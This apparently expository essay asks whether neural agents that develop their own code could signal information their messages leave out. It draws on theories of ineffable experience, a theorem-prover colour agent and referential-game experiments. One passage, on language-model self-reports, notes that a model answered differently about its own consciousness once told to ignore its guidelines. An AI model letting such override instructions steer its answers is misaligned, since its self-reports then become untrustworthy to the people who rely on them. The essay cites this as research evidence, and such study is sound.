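# Emergent communication between neural agents as a test of whether they signal what they cannot describe

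## Why experience seems indescribable, and why agents without human text are of interest

Emergent communication is a field of machine learning in which researchers give two or more neural networks a shared task and a channel for passing symbols. The networks start without a vocabulary, and the symbols acquire meaning during training. Researchers mostly use this set-up to study how languages begin or to help machines coordinate, but it may also shed light on why people widely report that words fail to capture what they see, hear and feel. The relevant experiments use networks that never learn from human text, so they can't have copied this idea from it. If such networks came to signal something similar, the idea would look less like a product of culture and more like a result of how certain systems process information. Their never doing so, even in games where the signal would help them,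 would be some evidence that the idea is cultural.

Philosophers call an experience ineffable when it seems impossible to describe fully. Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, asks the reader to look at a glass of milk at sunset. The way the milk looks to the reader at that moment is a quale (plural "qualia"). Suppose the reader phones a friend and describes the milk as white, but turning orange, and a bit pink near the rim. The friend gets the idea, but if she had to pick the right shade from a paint chart of a thousand, she would probably miss. The caller can keep adding words and will still feel that something is missing.

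The feeling that experience is indescribable can make consciousness seem beyond physical explanation, because people easily mistake a thing nobody can describe for a thing no physical theory could contain. The "hard problem" of consciousness is the question of why and how physical processes in the brain give rise to experience at all. *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers, 2018) separates this from a second question, the meta-problem, which is why people think consciousness is hard to explain. The meta-problem concerns what people say and believe, so an account of the mechanism that produces those statements and beliefs could in principle answer it, whatever experience turns out to be. Explaining why people call their experiences indescribable would answer part of it. Researchers can also study the question in artificial systems, because it is about mechanism.

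### Ineffability as lost information

In *Sources of richness and ineffability for phenomenally conscious states*, Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical explanation of why experience seems indescribable. They call a state rich if it contains a lot of information, and ineffable to the extent that this information is lost when the state is described.

Both ideas have standard measures. Let X be a state that can take many values, each with probability p(x). Its richness is its Shannon entropy,

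H(X) = E[−log₂ p(x)],

which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out which value X has. Let Y be whatever comes out at the other end, say a sentence. The ineffability of X with respect to Y is the conditional entropy,

H(X|Y) = H(X) − I(X;Y),

where I(X;Y), the mutual information, is the amount that Y reveals about X. So ineffability is the uncertainty about the state that remains after one has heard the sentence. It comes in degrees, and an experience can be partly communicable and partly ineffable at once, which is how the phone call about the milk seems to go.

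Ji and colleagues then follow the information from stage to stage. The first big loss comes in working memory, which holds the few things a person currently has in mind. They model it as a system with attractors, stable patterns of activity towards which nearby patterns drift. Similarly, a marble dropped into an egg box rolls to the bottom of one cup, and afterwards an observer can tell which cup it fell into but not where in the cup it landed. Networks can acquire attractors from training alone. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment by Sussillo and Barak, who trained a small recurrent network to keep track of the last signal, plus or minus, on each of three input channels. The trained network had eight stable points, one for each possible combination of signals.

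The account uses global workspace theory to explain why speech would draw on the settled state instead of the whole path that led there. On this theory, the brain makes a representation available to speech and long-term memory only if it amplifies the representation and holds it for long enough, perhaps a tenth of a second. If X is the whole trajectory of activity and A is the attractor where it ends, then H(A|X) = 0 because the trajectory determines the attractor, and H(X|A) > 0 because many trajectories end in the same attractor. Writing the joint entropy in two ways gives H(X) = H(A) + H(X|A), so the attractor must contain less information than the trajectory.

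Speech loses more information. The message M depends only on the attractor A, and no later step can restore what an earlier one discarded (the data processing inequality). So if S is the experience, the message leaves at least as much uncertainty about it as the attractor does, or H(S|M) ≥ H(S|A). A text of n characters takes at most 8n bits to store, while the activity of up to about 100 billion neurons determines the state behind it. Ji and colleagues do not say which stage is the conscious one, and their argument does not depend on it. Even if consciousness is no richer than the contents of working memory, as some theorists hold, a short sentence leaves out much of what that memory holds.

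The last loss happens in the listener. Shannon's measure does badly here, because it registers only statistical pairing. If Bob thought of Beethoven whenever Alice talked about tennis, Alice's thoughts would be easy to infer from Bob's, and nobody would say that he had understood her. The paper therefore switches to Kolmogorov complexity: K(x|y) is the length of the shortest computer program that produces x when given y. On this measure Ji and colleagues prove a bound. On average,

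K(experience | message, listener's brain) ≤ H(S|m) + K(speaker's brain | listener's brain) + a constant.

The more the two brains differ, the higher the upper bound on how much the listener can miss. This is only a maximum, so a listener with a very different brain could still miss little. They apply the bound to Mary, the philosopher Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist, who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived in a black-and-white room. On their reading, she lacks a brain that responds to red as other people's do, and memorising a description of that response does not give her such a brain.

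The account so far explains why descriptions fall short, but not why people notice that they do. Ji and colleagues address this with a further claim, the one that experiments with artificial agents could test. The amount of information a system loses is a function of its own states, so the system can in principle approximate it. Some dimensions of an attractor state might estimate the size of its basin (the set of states that lead to it), and basin size measures how much detail was lost on the way. Because speech has access to the attractor, the system could then report that it had lost detail, even though it could not report the detail itself.

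In experiments in 1960, George Sperling briefly showed people a grid of characters. When prompted for any one row, of about four characters, they could generally report it. They could not then report the other rows, yet they insisted that they had seen more. Ji and colleagues propose that working memory held the prompted row, a summary of the grid and an estimate of what the summary left out. They suggest that such an estimate would be useful to a speaker, for instance in anticipating what a listener will be unsure about.

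This is a proposal about what could happen. The paper contains no simulation of a network that estimates its own information loss, and it acknowledges that it does not consider the learning objectives that would push a network towards one internal organisation or another. The theory therefore leaves open whether a system that loses information would come to represent that loss without somebody arranging it.

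### A rival explanation: nothing for the words to map

Jakab (2000), in *Ineffability of qualia*, argues that experiences seem indescribable because of their form, whereas Ji and colleagues attribute this to the amount of information. In his view, many sensory experiences have no parts. Such an experience can indicate only that some state of affairs is present, as a warning light does. Language works by combining elements, so a mechanism that converts perceptions into sentences has no structure to translate in a simple sensation.

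A listener can follow the instruction "imagine a blue triangle" if she already connects the words "blue" and "triangle" with experiences, because she can combine the two. No such instruction will give the experience of blue to someone who has never had it. Once that person has seen blue, she can attach a label to it, but the label is only associated with the experience and does not describe it.

According to Metzinger and Walde (2000), in *Commentary on Jakab's Ineffability of Qualia*, Jakab counts something as a part of an experience when a person can discern it within the experience and can also experience it separately from the rest. By this test, red and yellow are parts of orange, since people discern both in it and can see each without the other. Pure red has a hue, a brightness and a saturation, but these don't count as parts because nobody has ever seen a hue without brightness.

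They agree with Jakab that no description gives someone an experience of a type she has never had. They doubt his explanation. Suppose red did have parts. Those parts would either lack parts themselves, in which case the ineffability returns one level down, or have parts in turn, and so on for ever. At no finite stage would the whole be expressible, so missing structure cannot be the cause. I find this weaker than it looks → 

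since Jakab asks for labels as well as structure, and the regress shows only that structure is not enough by itself.

The evidence from colour vision is a stronger objection. If an evenly lit, uniformly coloured field (a Ganzfeld) fills a person's whole view, the colour fades, typically within three to six minutes. In one study by Walter Cohen, 5 of 16 observers at times stopped having any visual experience. Jakab's second condition requires that a part be able to stand alone, but red seems to occur only as an aspect of a larger scene.

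Metzinger and Walde also argue that what counts as simple depends on the mechanism that reads it. Their example, which follows work by the philosopher Diana Raffman, is a pair of neighbouring shades, turquoise34 and turquoise35. People can tell the two apart side by side, but if they see only one of them after a short break, they cannot say which it is. The only colours they can still identify after the break are pure red, yellow, green and blue. Thousands of colours are therefore simple for attention, but only four are simple for memory. Dennett (2015), in *Why do qualia seem so simple and ineffable?*, adds that what seems simple can change, as when wine enthusiasts and music lovers train themselves to pick out elements in what used to seem unanalysable.

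Both points fit Ji and colleagues' account better than Jakab's. Reducing thousands of shades to four categories loses information between perception and memory, and if ineffability comes in degrees, training should be able to reduce that loss. Jakab may still be right that some of what people mean by ineffability has to do with form. Experiments with networks can measure lost information, but they will not easily show whether form matters too, because a network that receives a colour as three numbers already has something like parts to report.

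### The trouble with asking a language model

Simply asking a chatbot whether it has inner states it cannot describe would provide very little evidence.

In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers (2023) discusses LaMDA, the Google system that an engineer believed to be sentient. He argues that its talk about consciousness is weak evidence that it is conscious, because its developers trained it on a vast body of text in which people talk about consciousness. In *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, Khadangi (2026) describes how people write about their experiences, the writing becomes training data, and the model returns it in the first person to a reader who fills in the feeling from her own life. People also write that their experiences are hard to describe, so a model can repeat this claim too. One of Khadangi's invented examples of model output begins "I cannot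 explain it clearly, but there is a diffuse feeling of unease".

A model that outputs "no words can capture this" may have learned the phrase from human text, or something in its architecture may register what its words leave out. The output is quite probable under both hypotheses, so it does little to favour one over the other.

Denials of consciousness are no more reliable. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced the wording of such statements through the training of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurred in Pythia's main training corpus, and occurred 0.28 times per billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text) in the corpus she used to stand in for OLMo 2's. In the small set of example dialogues that trained OLMo 2 to behave as an assistant, it occurred between 2,400 and 2,900 times per billion. When asked directly whether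 it was conscious, the finished model said no in 23 of 25 answers. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25. These models are small, with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and the exact figures may not hold for larger ones.

Other results are mixed. Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, used prompts that avoid the word "consciousness" and direct a model to attend to its own processing. Models that otherwise deny having experience then reported it. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, asked models of up to 120 billion parameters more than a hundred questions, and the models consistently denied being sentient. Kaiser and Enderby then trained classifiers on the models' internal activity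 to look for a belief at odds with the output, and found no clear sign of one. This method is better than taking the output at face value, but it cannot settle where a belief came from, because training text can shape a model's internal states as well as its output.

Chalmers therefore poses a challenge, based on a test proposed by Susan Schneider and Ed Turner: build a language model that describes features of consciousness without training it on anything in the vicinity. That condition is hard to meet. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) considers WikiBERT, a model trained mainly on Wikipedia, as a cleaner case, but Wikipedia also has articles on consciousness, and WikiBERT cannot generate text. Filtering out all talk of seeing, feeling and being lost for words would presumably remove much of the language too.

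Agents that invent their own code avoid the problem because they never read human text. But researchers can't ask them questions, so they have to work out what a symbol means from when the sender uses it and what the receiver does with it. Šekrst holds that a report is evidence about a state only if it is about the system producing it and the state is among its causes. An advantage of a game with two small networks is that an experimenter can test for that causal link by recording the state, changing it, and seeing whether the symbol changes.

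### The referential game

The standard experiment is based on the signalling games that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A sender observes the situation and sends a signal, a receiver sees only the signal and acts, and both gain if the act suits the situation. The signals have no meaning beforehand, and any pairing of signals with situations will work if both players keep to it.

In a referential game, a sender tries to communicate a target to a receiver. Lazaridou and Baroni's 2020 survey, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, describes a version from 2017. The sender network receives two photographs, say of a dog and a car, with one marked as the target, and sends one symbol from a fixed alphabet. The receiver network gets the symbol and the same two photographs in random order, and picks one. If it picks the target, both networks receive a reward.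 Over many games, training adjusts their weights according to the reward. In other versions, the receiver chooses among more candidates or has to reconstruct the target from the message alone.

The experimenter fixes the vocabulary size (the number of different symbols) and the message length. With V symbols and messages of exactly L symbols, there are V^L possible messages, so a message can carry at most L × log₂ V bits. This maximum is the channel capacity. The emergent code is the mapping from inputs to messages that the agents learn in training.

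The networks exchange discrete symbols because, as Lazaridou and Baroni point out, a continuous link would give each network access to the other's internal states and in effect turn the pair into one large network. But discrete symbols make training harder than lists of continuous numbers would. Neural networks learn by working out how a tiny change in each weight would change the error, and a choice between symbol 3 and symbol 4 does not change by tiny amounts.

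There are two common ways round this. In reinforcement learning, usually with a rule called REINFORCE, the sender picks its symbols at random according to its current probabilities, and training then shifts the weights in proportion to

reward × gradient of log p(message | input),

so that messages which led to success become more likely. The method is simple and noisy. The alternative, Gumbel-softmax, replaces the choice with a smooth approximation during training. For each symbol i, with probability pᵢ, it draws a random number gᵢ from a particular distribution (the Gumbel) and computes

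yᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ).

At a low temperature τ, nearly all the weight falls on one symbol, yet the output still varies smoothly, so the error signal can travel back from receiver to sender. After training, the sender emits single symbols. Measurements of capacity must distinguish the two cases, because a blend of symbols can carry more information than a single symbol.

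### 1,024 colours and 64 messages

A small example makes the quantities concrete. Suppose there are 1,024 colours, all equally likely to be the target, and the sender's internal state identifies each of them exactly. The richness of that state is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. The sender has 8 symbols and sends two at a time, which gives 8² = 64 messages and a capacity of 6 bits. A message cannot reveal more than the channel carries, so

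H(X|M) = H(X) − I(X;M) ≥ 10 − 6 = 4 bits.

However well the networks learn, the messages leave out at least 4 bits of information about the colour. If the sender uses all 64 messages and always gives a colour the same one, each message covers 16 colours on average. The loss is smallest, at 4 bits, when every message covers exactly 16. A code that used one message for 512 colours and spread the other 512 over the remaining 63 messages would have the same average but lose about 6 bits. Longer messages can carry more information. Three symbols still leave out at least 1 bit, but four allow 4,096 messages, enough to give every colour its own.

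How much the loss lowers the reward depends on the receiver's task. If the receiver must name the exact colour out of 1,024, then with the even code it succeeds once in 16 tries. If it only has to choose between the target and one other colour drawn at random, the message fails to separate them only when both fall in the same group of 16. That happens in 15 cases out of 1,023, and the receiver guesses correctly in half of those, so it scores about 99.3 per cent. The message lacks the same 4 bits in both games, but this barely lowers the reward in the second.

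In the example, anyone with the code table can calculate the 4-bit loss, but the sender need not contain anything that represents it. Similarly, a thumbnail loses most of a photograph's detail, and no pixel in it records that loss. To signal that its message leaves something out, the sender would need an internal quantity that tracks what the message omits, and its choice of symbol would have to depend on that quantity. A programmer can build both into a system by hand. Training might also produce them, but an experimenter cannot determine whether it has from a high score or a measured loss of 4 bits.

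## A program written to judge its colours indescribable

In 2017 the programmer Buck Shlegeris wrote a small Python agent that answers questions about colours it has received but cannot state which colours they were, although its memory holds the answer. He wrote it for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that was then looking into which beings matter morally. *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes the agent and why it was built. Critics complain that illusionism (roughly, the view that consciousness is a trick of introspection) and related theories are too sketchy to explain what people say about their experiences, whereas a working program has to be specific. Muehlhauser also wanted to test his suspicion that a fairly simple program would satisfy many published theories of consciousness.

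The agent accepts two kinds of command, one telling it that it has "experienced" a colour and the other asking it a question. Each colour is a whole number from 0 to 255, arranged in a circle so 255 and 0 are neighbours. If 20 is red, 21 is a very slightly different red. The agent stores the numbers in the order they arrive.

To answer a question, the agent passes a list of axioms to Z3, a theorem prover, which works out what follows from them. The axioms give the sizes of the differences between the stored colours but omit the colours' own numbers. They also don't cover how the reasoning works or why the numbers are missing.

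### A session with three colours

Suppose somebody shows the agent colours 20, 30 and 250. Z3 receives three facts: the first and second colours differ by 10, the first and third by 26, and the second and third by 36, measured the short way round the circle.

When asked whether the first colour is the same as the second, the agent replies no, because the difference between them is not 0. It judges the first more similar to the second than to the third, because a difference of 10 is less than a difference of 26. But when asked whether the first colour is 20, it replies "I don't know".

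Shlegeris explains the logic behind these replies in *A software agent illustrating some features of an illusionist account of consciousness*, a guide published with the code. A statement is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes it true, and valid if every assignment does, so it is valid exactly when its negation is not satisfiable. Z3 can therefore look for values that fit the axioms and make the statement true, and for values that fit them and make it false. If it finds only the first kind, the answer is yes, and if it finds only the second, the answer is no. If it finds both, it reports that the statement and its negation are both possible, which Muehlhauser translates as "I don't know". If it finds neither, the axioms contradict each other.

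For the statement "the first colour is 20", both searches succeed. The values 20, 30 and 250 fit the three differences and make the statement true, but moving every colour 100 steps round the circle gives 120, 130 and 94, which also fit and make it false. There are 512 sets of values that fit, because the first colour could be any of the 256 numbers, and each choice allows two mirror-image arrangements of the other two colours. Three colours drawn at random carry 24 bits of information, and the differences leave log₂ 512 = 9 of those bits undetermined.

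Showing the agent more colours would not help. A hundred random colours carry 800 bits, and except in rare cases the differences between them leave 9 of those bits undetermined, because rotating or reflecting the whole colour circle preserves every difference. This loss stays the same as colours are added, whereas the total loss of the 64-message channel in the earlier example grew by at least 4 bits with each colour.

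### Relations without the things related

Ji and colleagues attribute ineffability to lost information, and Jakab attributes it to a lack of parts. Shlegeris's agent illustrates another possibility, that the part of a system that answers questions may have access to how its states compare, but not to the states themselves or the reason for this. Similarly, people can easily say that red is more like orange than like blue, but struggle to say what red itself is like.

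Muehlhauser links the mechanism to a 1990 paper by Chalmers, which he quotes. Three kinds of cone in the eye reduce the spectrum of incoming light to a few quantities, and later stages recode these on red–green, yellow–blue and light–dark scales. Speakers have access only to the result, so they cannot report the wavelengths or how fast the neurons are firing. They can say only that two patches look different and, if asked how, that one is red and the other green. Chalmers adds that heavier recoding seems to make an experience stranger. That would explain why colours and tastes puzzle people more than shapes do, since the visual system preserves shape rather well.

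By 2018 Chalmers thought that a lack of access to the underlying processes could not be the whole explanation. A computer's processes don't seem non-physical, even to someone who has no idea how they are carried out. Introspection doesn't reveal the mechanism behind a belief that Paris is in France either, yet beliefs seem much less mysterious than the look of red. He finds more promise in the idea that the brain attributes simple qualities to things as an efficient way to keep track of their similarities. Tracking the similarities among 256 colours pair by pair would involve 32,640 pairs, but 256 labels would be enough. A system that used such labels without access to what lay behind them would represent each colour as having a simple quality of its own.

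Shlegeris's agent has labels of this kind in its memory, but its reasoning system never receives them. According to Muehlhauser, the agent still judges that each colour has some absolute value. This follows from first-order logic alone. Z3 can prove that the first colour has some value, but for each particular number, it can neither prove nor refute that the colour has that value. This combination is the closest the program comes to judging its colours indescribable.

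Z3's reply is not very close to a person's judgement that an experience is ineffable. Z3 returns the same reply to any question the axioms leave open, whether or not the agent's memory holds the answer, so the reply does not distinguish a detail the agent has stored but cannot reach from one it never had. People who call an experience ineffable do make this distinction. For example, the caller describing the milk would insist that she can see its colour perfectly well and only lacks the words.

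In an appendix to Muehlhauser's report, Shlegeris mentions a reasoning step that might help close this gap. The philosopher David Armstrong suggested in 1968 that people slide from "I do not perceive that X is Y" to "I perceive that X is not Y". He compared this to a stage illusion in which a sheet covers a woman's head and she appears to have none. Shlegeris could not express this step directly in first-order logic, because it is a claim about the agent's own deductions. Chalmers objects that the slide is far from automatic, since someone whose head is behind another person's does not normally look headless. The program therefore has no step that leads from "I can't tell" to "there is something here that cannot be told", and it isn't clear what leads people from one to the other.

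### Whether two agents' colours match

The agent's other main result concerns the inverted spectrum, the old puzzle of whether strawberries might give one person the experience that grass gives another. Z3 checks whether any two agents have the same experience of any given hue, and finds that both the statement and its negation are possible. Deriving this requires only the belief that other agents' colour experiences stand in the same relations to each other as one's own. Turning or flipping the second agent's colour circle preserves all those relations, so the two agents' experiences match on some assignments and not on others.

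Shlegeris would have liked to reach the stronger conclusion that two systems can never find out whether their qualia are the same, whatever questions they ask each other. He reports that first-order logic cannot express this, though he believes modal logic can. Modal logics add operators for notions such as possibility and knowledge.

An outside observer can prove a version of it in a few lines. Suppose agent B's number for every hue is agent A's number plus a constant k, counting round the circle. The agents' answers depend only on differences between numbers, so k cancels out. The conversation is therefore the same for all 256 values of k, including 0, where the agents match, and neither agent can work out k from it. The proof requires comparing whole conversations, which the agent cannot do from its axioms.

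The website Reducing Suffering describes a different hand-written agent, which stores colours as arbitrary codes, and discusses how a programmer might swap its green and blue. Swapping only the two codes makes no difference that matters. Swapping the words as well gives an agent that associates "green" with the ocean. If the programmer also swaps the associations, the agent calls the light from grass "blue" and connects it with the sea, which is wrong about the world. Every swap is therefore either trivial or detectable. In Shlegeris's agent, k is an arbitrary code of the same kind. A programmer could read it from the memory, and changing it would not alter the agent's replies to questions about how colours compare. The reply that inversion is possible is therefore poor evidence that there is anything of substance to invert.

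*Virtual machines and consciousness* (Sloman and Chrisley, 2003) went further and argued that for some machines the question makes no sense. *Functionalism, Revisionism, and Qualia* (Chrisley and Sloman, 2016) repeats the argument almost word for word. The papers describe a machine, A, that monitors its own internal states and sorts them into categories through a self-organising process, with no programmer supplying the categories. One of these categories, C, has meaning for A only through its place among A's other categories and the history that produced them. A can wonder whether another machine, B, has a state related to B as C is related to A. It cannot sensibly wonder whether B has states of type C, because A's monitors classify only A's states. This holds even if the machines have identical designs and histories. Chrisley and Sloman compare the question to asking whether two locations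 are the same when their frames of reference are moving relative to each other, which is grammatical but has no answer.

The argument applies only to categories for internal states. On this account, different users can share the content of colour words because the words refer to properties of objects in a common environment. Two machines could therefore agree on a word for the colour of strawberries even if their inner categories were impossible to compare. The inner states themselves are not private, since an engineer with the right debugging tools could in principle inspect them. Only certain ways of thinking about the states are private, though the states themselves would probably seem private to the machine.

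If Chrisley and Sloman are right, Shlegeris's program should reject the question of whether Bob's and Jane's colour experiences are the same. It can answer because its logic sorts everything into types and gives both experiences the same type, ColorQuale, so Z3 can test whether they are equal. Shlegeris supplied that shared type, and machines that formed their own categories would not have one.

The philosopher Pete Mandik, criticising a related view, objects that it treats a difference in who is thinking as a difference in what the experience is like. He argues that two physically identical people, both looking at something red, could surely each know what it is like to be the other. Chrisley and Sloman reply that in their sense even exact duplicates do not know this. But then the privacy they have derived seems to amount to little. Chalmers complains about explanations that rest on concepts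 like "this state", because pointing at a state leaves its nature open and gives no obvious reason for puzzlement. Sloman and Chrisley's categories do have more content than a bare "this", since each gets its meaning from its relations to the others. But a duplicate would have all the same relations, so the only remaining difference is that the states are A's.

### What the designers put in

Muehlhauser was not very encouraged by the project. He did not think the agent was a compelling reply to the critics, or close to being something that mattered morally. He had hoped to keep adding mechanisms until consciousness researchers had trouble naming any feature of human consciousness that the agent lacked. He came to believe three or even five mechanisms would not be enough, and that an explanation of ten would be so long that hardly anyone would read it. Before starting, he had guessed that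 coding a proposed mechanism would reveal something interesting about it, such as a hidden incoherence or a simpler alternative, in perhaps 20 per cent of cases. He lowered that estimate afterwards.

Much of the code served the theorem prover, Z3, and had nothing to do with consciousness. Z3 often failed to prove what Shlegeris wanted unless he phrased it in a very particular way. He concluded that their problems, which were simple but posed in complicated logics, were a poor fit for Z3, which suits complicated problems in simple logics. They did not plan to continue, although Muehlhauser was open to funding the right team to make a more serious attempt.

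The agent's answers depend heavily on the choice of axioms. In Shlegeris's sample session, it answers that someone can have an illusion of red, but that Buck cannot have an illusion that he is experiencing redness. The second answer follows from the philosopher François Kammerer's definition of an illusion, which is the mental state someone would be in if they were correctly perceiving a thing, but without the thing being there. Anyone who correctly perceives their own experience of red is having that experience, so someone under an illusion of having it would have to both have it and lack it.

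Chalmers doubts that this explains why people are so sure of their experiences, because they resist the claim that they have no experiences just as strongly as the claim that their experiences are illusions, and the first claim doesn't use the concept of an illusion. The program cannot help settle the disagreement, since it contains Kammerer's definition only because Muehlhauser suggested the theory and Shlegeris coded it.

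The agent on Reducing Suffering is an even plainer case, since its author wrote it to print such replies. Given light with a wavelength of 662, it prints that it sees red, that this brings fire engines to mind and that seeing red feels like something. Shlegeris's agent does better, because Z3 derives the "I don't know" from the axioms. If he had added the first colour's number to them, the answer to "is it 20?" would have been yes. The program therefore establishes that a system with these axioms, and this barrier between memory and reasoning, will return such replies. But Muehlhauser and Shlegeris chose the axioms and the barrier to reproduce human judgements they had selected beforehand. The agent also had no task at which "I don't know" could have made it more or less successful, so it gave that answer only because its designers had arranged for it.

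## Image games: what the messages carry and what stays inside the sender

Shlegeris decided in advance what his agent could report about its colours. When agents instead learn a code by playing a referential game, researchers have to work out afterwards what the symbols convey and what else the sender's network contains. Agents scored nearly perfectly in the early games with photographs, but a second team noticed that the symbols probably did not mean what they seemed to.

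### Two photographs and one symbol

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, trained pairs of networks on the two-photograph game described earlier. For each of 463 everyday concepts, such as cat, apple and car, they sampled 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Instead of pixels, the agents received a list of numbers for each picture, produced by VGG, an existing network that could sort photographs into 1,000 named categories. The list held either VGG's scores for those categories or the 4,096 values of an earlier layer.

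Each agent learned its own way to turn each list into 50 numbers. The sender then picked one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100, and the receiver pointed to the picture that best matched the symbol. The researchers tried an "agnostic" sender, which worked from both lists joined end to end, and an "informed" sender, which was built to compare the two pictures number by number.

After training, pairs with an informed sender found the target in 100 per cent of test games, and pairs with an agnostic sender in 99 per cent. But given 100 symbols, the informed sender used 58 or 38, depending on the type of input, while the agnostic sender used only 2.

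To see whether the symbols matched human categories, Lazaridou and her co-authors grouped the objects by the symbol the sender most often used for them. They compared these groups with 20 categories, such as mammals, vehicles and weapons, and measured purity, the share of objects that belong to the most common category in their group. The informed sender's best purity was 46 per cent, 27 points above chance. The agnostic sender's was about 20 per cent, 15 points above chance, and its two symbols seemed to divide the objects roughly into living and non-living things. The researchers took these results as tentative evidence that the symbols stood for general concepts.

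That reading is doubtful, at least for the code with two symbols. Suppose one symbol meant "living" and the other "non-living", and half of all pictures showed living things. In half of the games, both pictures would belong to the same category and the receiver would have to guess. The agents could score at most 75 per cent, and no other way of assigning two symbols to single pictures would do better. Agents that score 99 per cent must therefore be using the symbols to compare the two pictures. A symbol might mean something like "the one with more of this", where "this" could be any property on which two pictures differ.

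The researchers also tried to push the agents towards concepts by showing the sender and receiver different photographs of the same two things. If the target was a dog, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier, so a code based on the details of one photograph should fail. Informed senders still reached 100 per cent, but purity rose only slightly, from 41 to 45 per cent with the larger vocabulary and from 32 to 37 per cent with the smaller one.

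### How the agents drifted from the pictures

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt both versions of the game to compare the sender's 50 internal numbers with the receiver's 50 and with VGG's 4,096. Because the tenth number in one list need not correspond to the tenth in another, they could not compare the lists directly. They instead used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that compares the relations between pictures.

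Suppose rᵢ is the list of numbers that one network produces for picture i. For every pair of pictures, the method computes the cosine similarity

s(i, j) = (rᵢ · rⱼ) / (‖rᵢ‖ ‖rⱼ‖),

which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. This gives one long table of similarities for the sender, one for the receiver and one for the input. The score for any two tables is their rank correlation (Spearman's ρ). It is 1 if both networks put the pairs in the same order from least to most similar. Bouchacourt and Baroni used 4,610 photographs that the agents had not met in training, which makes more than ten million pairs.

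The researchers expected the two agents' representations to grow similar to each other and to the input, since VGG's numbers already separate cats from cars. They trained 100 pairs of agents from different random starts, and 96 learned the game in which both agents receive the same photographs. In those 96 pairs, sender and receiver had an average similarity score of 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the input. In the four pairs that failed, the agents scored 0.39 with each other but stayed closer to the input, at 0.58 for the sender and 0.42 for the receiver. Early in training, the sender moved towards the input and the receiver did not. To reach a common code, the pair apparently had to move away from the similarities in the input.

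Two pictures of the same concept were less alike inside the sender than in the input. In the input, the average similarity of such pairs was 1.94 standard deviations above the mean for all pairs, and in the sender it was only 0.57 above. Two photographs of avocados fell from a similarity of 0.82 to −0.27, while a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. These results count against a fairly innocent explanation, that the agents might have stopped registering differences between dogs, which they never had to tell apart, while still keeping dogs apart from chairs. Psychologists find something like this in people and call it categorical perception. It would have made pictures of the same concept more alike inside the sender.

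The problem remained in the version with different photographs, which only 19 of the 100 pairs learned. In those pairs, the similarity score was 0.90 between the two agents, 0.40 between the sender and the input, and 0.37 between the receiver and the input. The agents' representations of pictures of the same concept still moved apart, though less than before.

Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the pictures with random numbers, which contained nothing that a person could name. The agents had trained only on photographs, and guessing would have succeeded 50 per cent of the time. The table shows their average success in per cent.

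| Agents trained on | Tested on the same photographs | Tested on different photographs | Tested on random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same photographs | 100 | 72 | 95 |
| Different photographs | 98 | 83 | 87 |

In a further test with 1,000 pairs of random inputs, the researchers swapped which input was the target, and the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99 per cent of cases. One would expect this from a code that compares two inputs, and it fits the arithmetic about two symbols.

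Bouchacourt and Baroni concluded that the agents had not extracted any information about concepts. I think the noise test alone is too weak to support that conclusion, because a rule that compares two lists of numbers will work on noise whether or not the network also contains information about dogs. The drifting avocados are better evidence, since they show what happened to the concepts inside the agents. But the noise test does show that agents can score almost perfectly without describing anything a person would see in the picture. If a symbol means "more of some property that no human has a word for", researchers will struggle even to state what the message left out, let alone compare it with the colour of Dennett's milk.

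### Whether bigger games changed the picture

These results are at least eight years old, and the agents were tiny. Other early work had similar results. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge ‘Naturally’ in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017) reported that most codes its agents invented earned nearly perfect rewards but were neither interpretable nor compositional. A compositional code builds complex messages from parts that have their own meanings. The codes became more like human language only when the researchers restricted how the agents could communicate.

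Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, used a more demanding game. The receiver chose among ten photographs of whole scenes, and each message consisted of six symbols from an alphabet of 64. Agents found the target in 80 per cent of games when the other nine pictures were random, and in 71 per cent when all ten contained the same kind of thing, such as giraffes. They used the smallest share of the available symbols in this second kind of game, 56 per cent against 66 to 73 per cent in the others, even though the sender had to convey finer differences. Levy and colleagues suspect that the agents relied on low-level features such as camera angle, background or object size. They did not test this directly, but the suspicion is much the same as in 2018.

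Vocabulary size matters for some properties. In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen (2025) varied the settings of a signalling game over hundreds of runs. They measured human-likeness by training a language model on the agents' messages and checking how well it then learned real languages. Their best codes had vocabularies of nearly 10,000 symbols and used about 1,000 of them, whereas only one of eight earlier systems they surveyed had a vocabulary above 70. By this measure, the best codes scored better than Hindi, which was an outlier, but remained well behind the other human languages tested. However, the measure is statistical, and a code can have the word frequencies of a human language even if its words mean "more of this than that".

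### Does the unsaid detail survive?

Testing for ineffability requires a sender whose internal state contains information that its message leaves out. I will call this information unsaid detail. It is easy to show that a message lacks detail, but the sender may lack that detail too. If so, a symbol meaning "there is more than I can say" would be false.

The reward in training depends only on whether the receiver finds the target, so the sender may leave out information that the game does not require. In *Focus on What's Informative and Ignore What's not*, Dessí, Crepaldi and colleagues (2019) studied a game with 1,024 objects, each defined by five features with four possible values. The sender had 1,100 symbols, enough to name every object separately. It used about 50, and the pair still scored 98.6 per cent because the receiver only had to tell the target from one other object. In each run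 the messages mostly conveyed three of the five features, and which three varied from run to run. When the researchers gave one feature the same value in 75 per cent of objects, the messages conveyed almost nothing about it.

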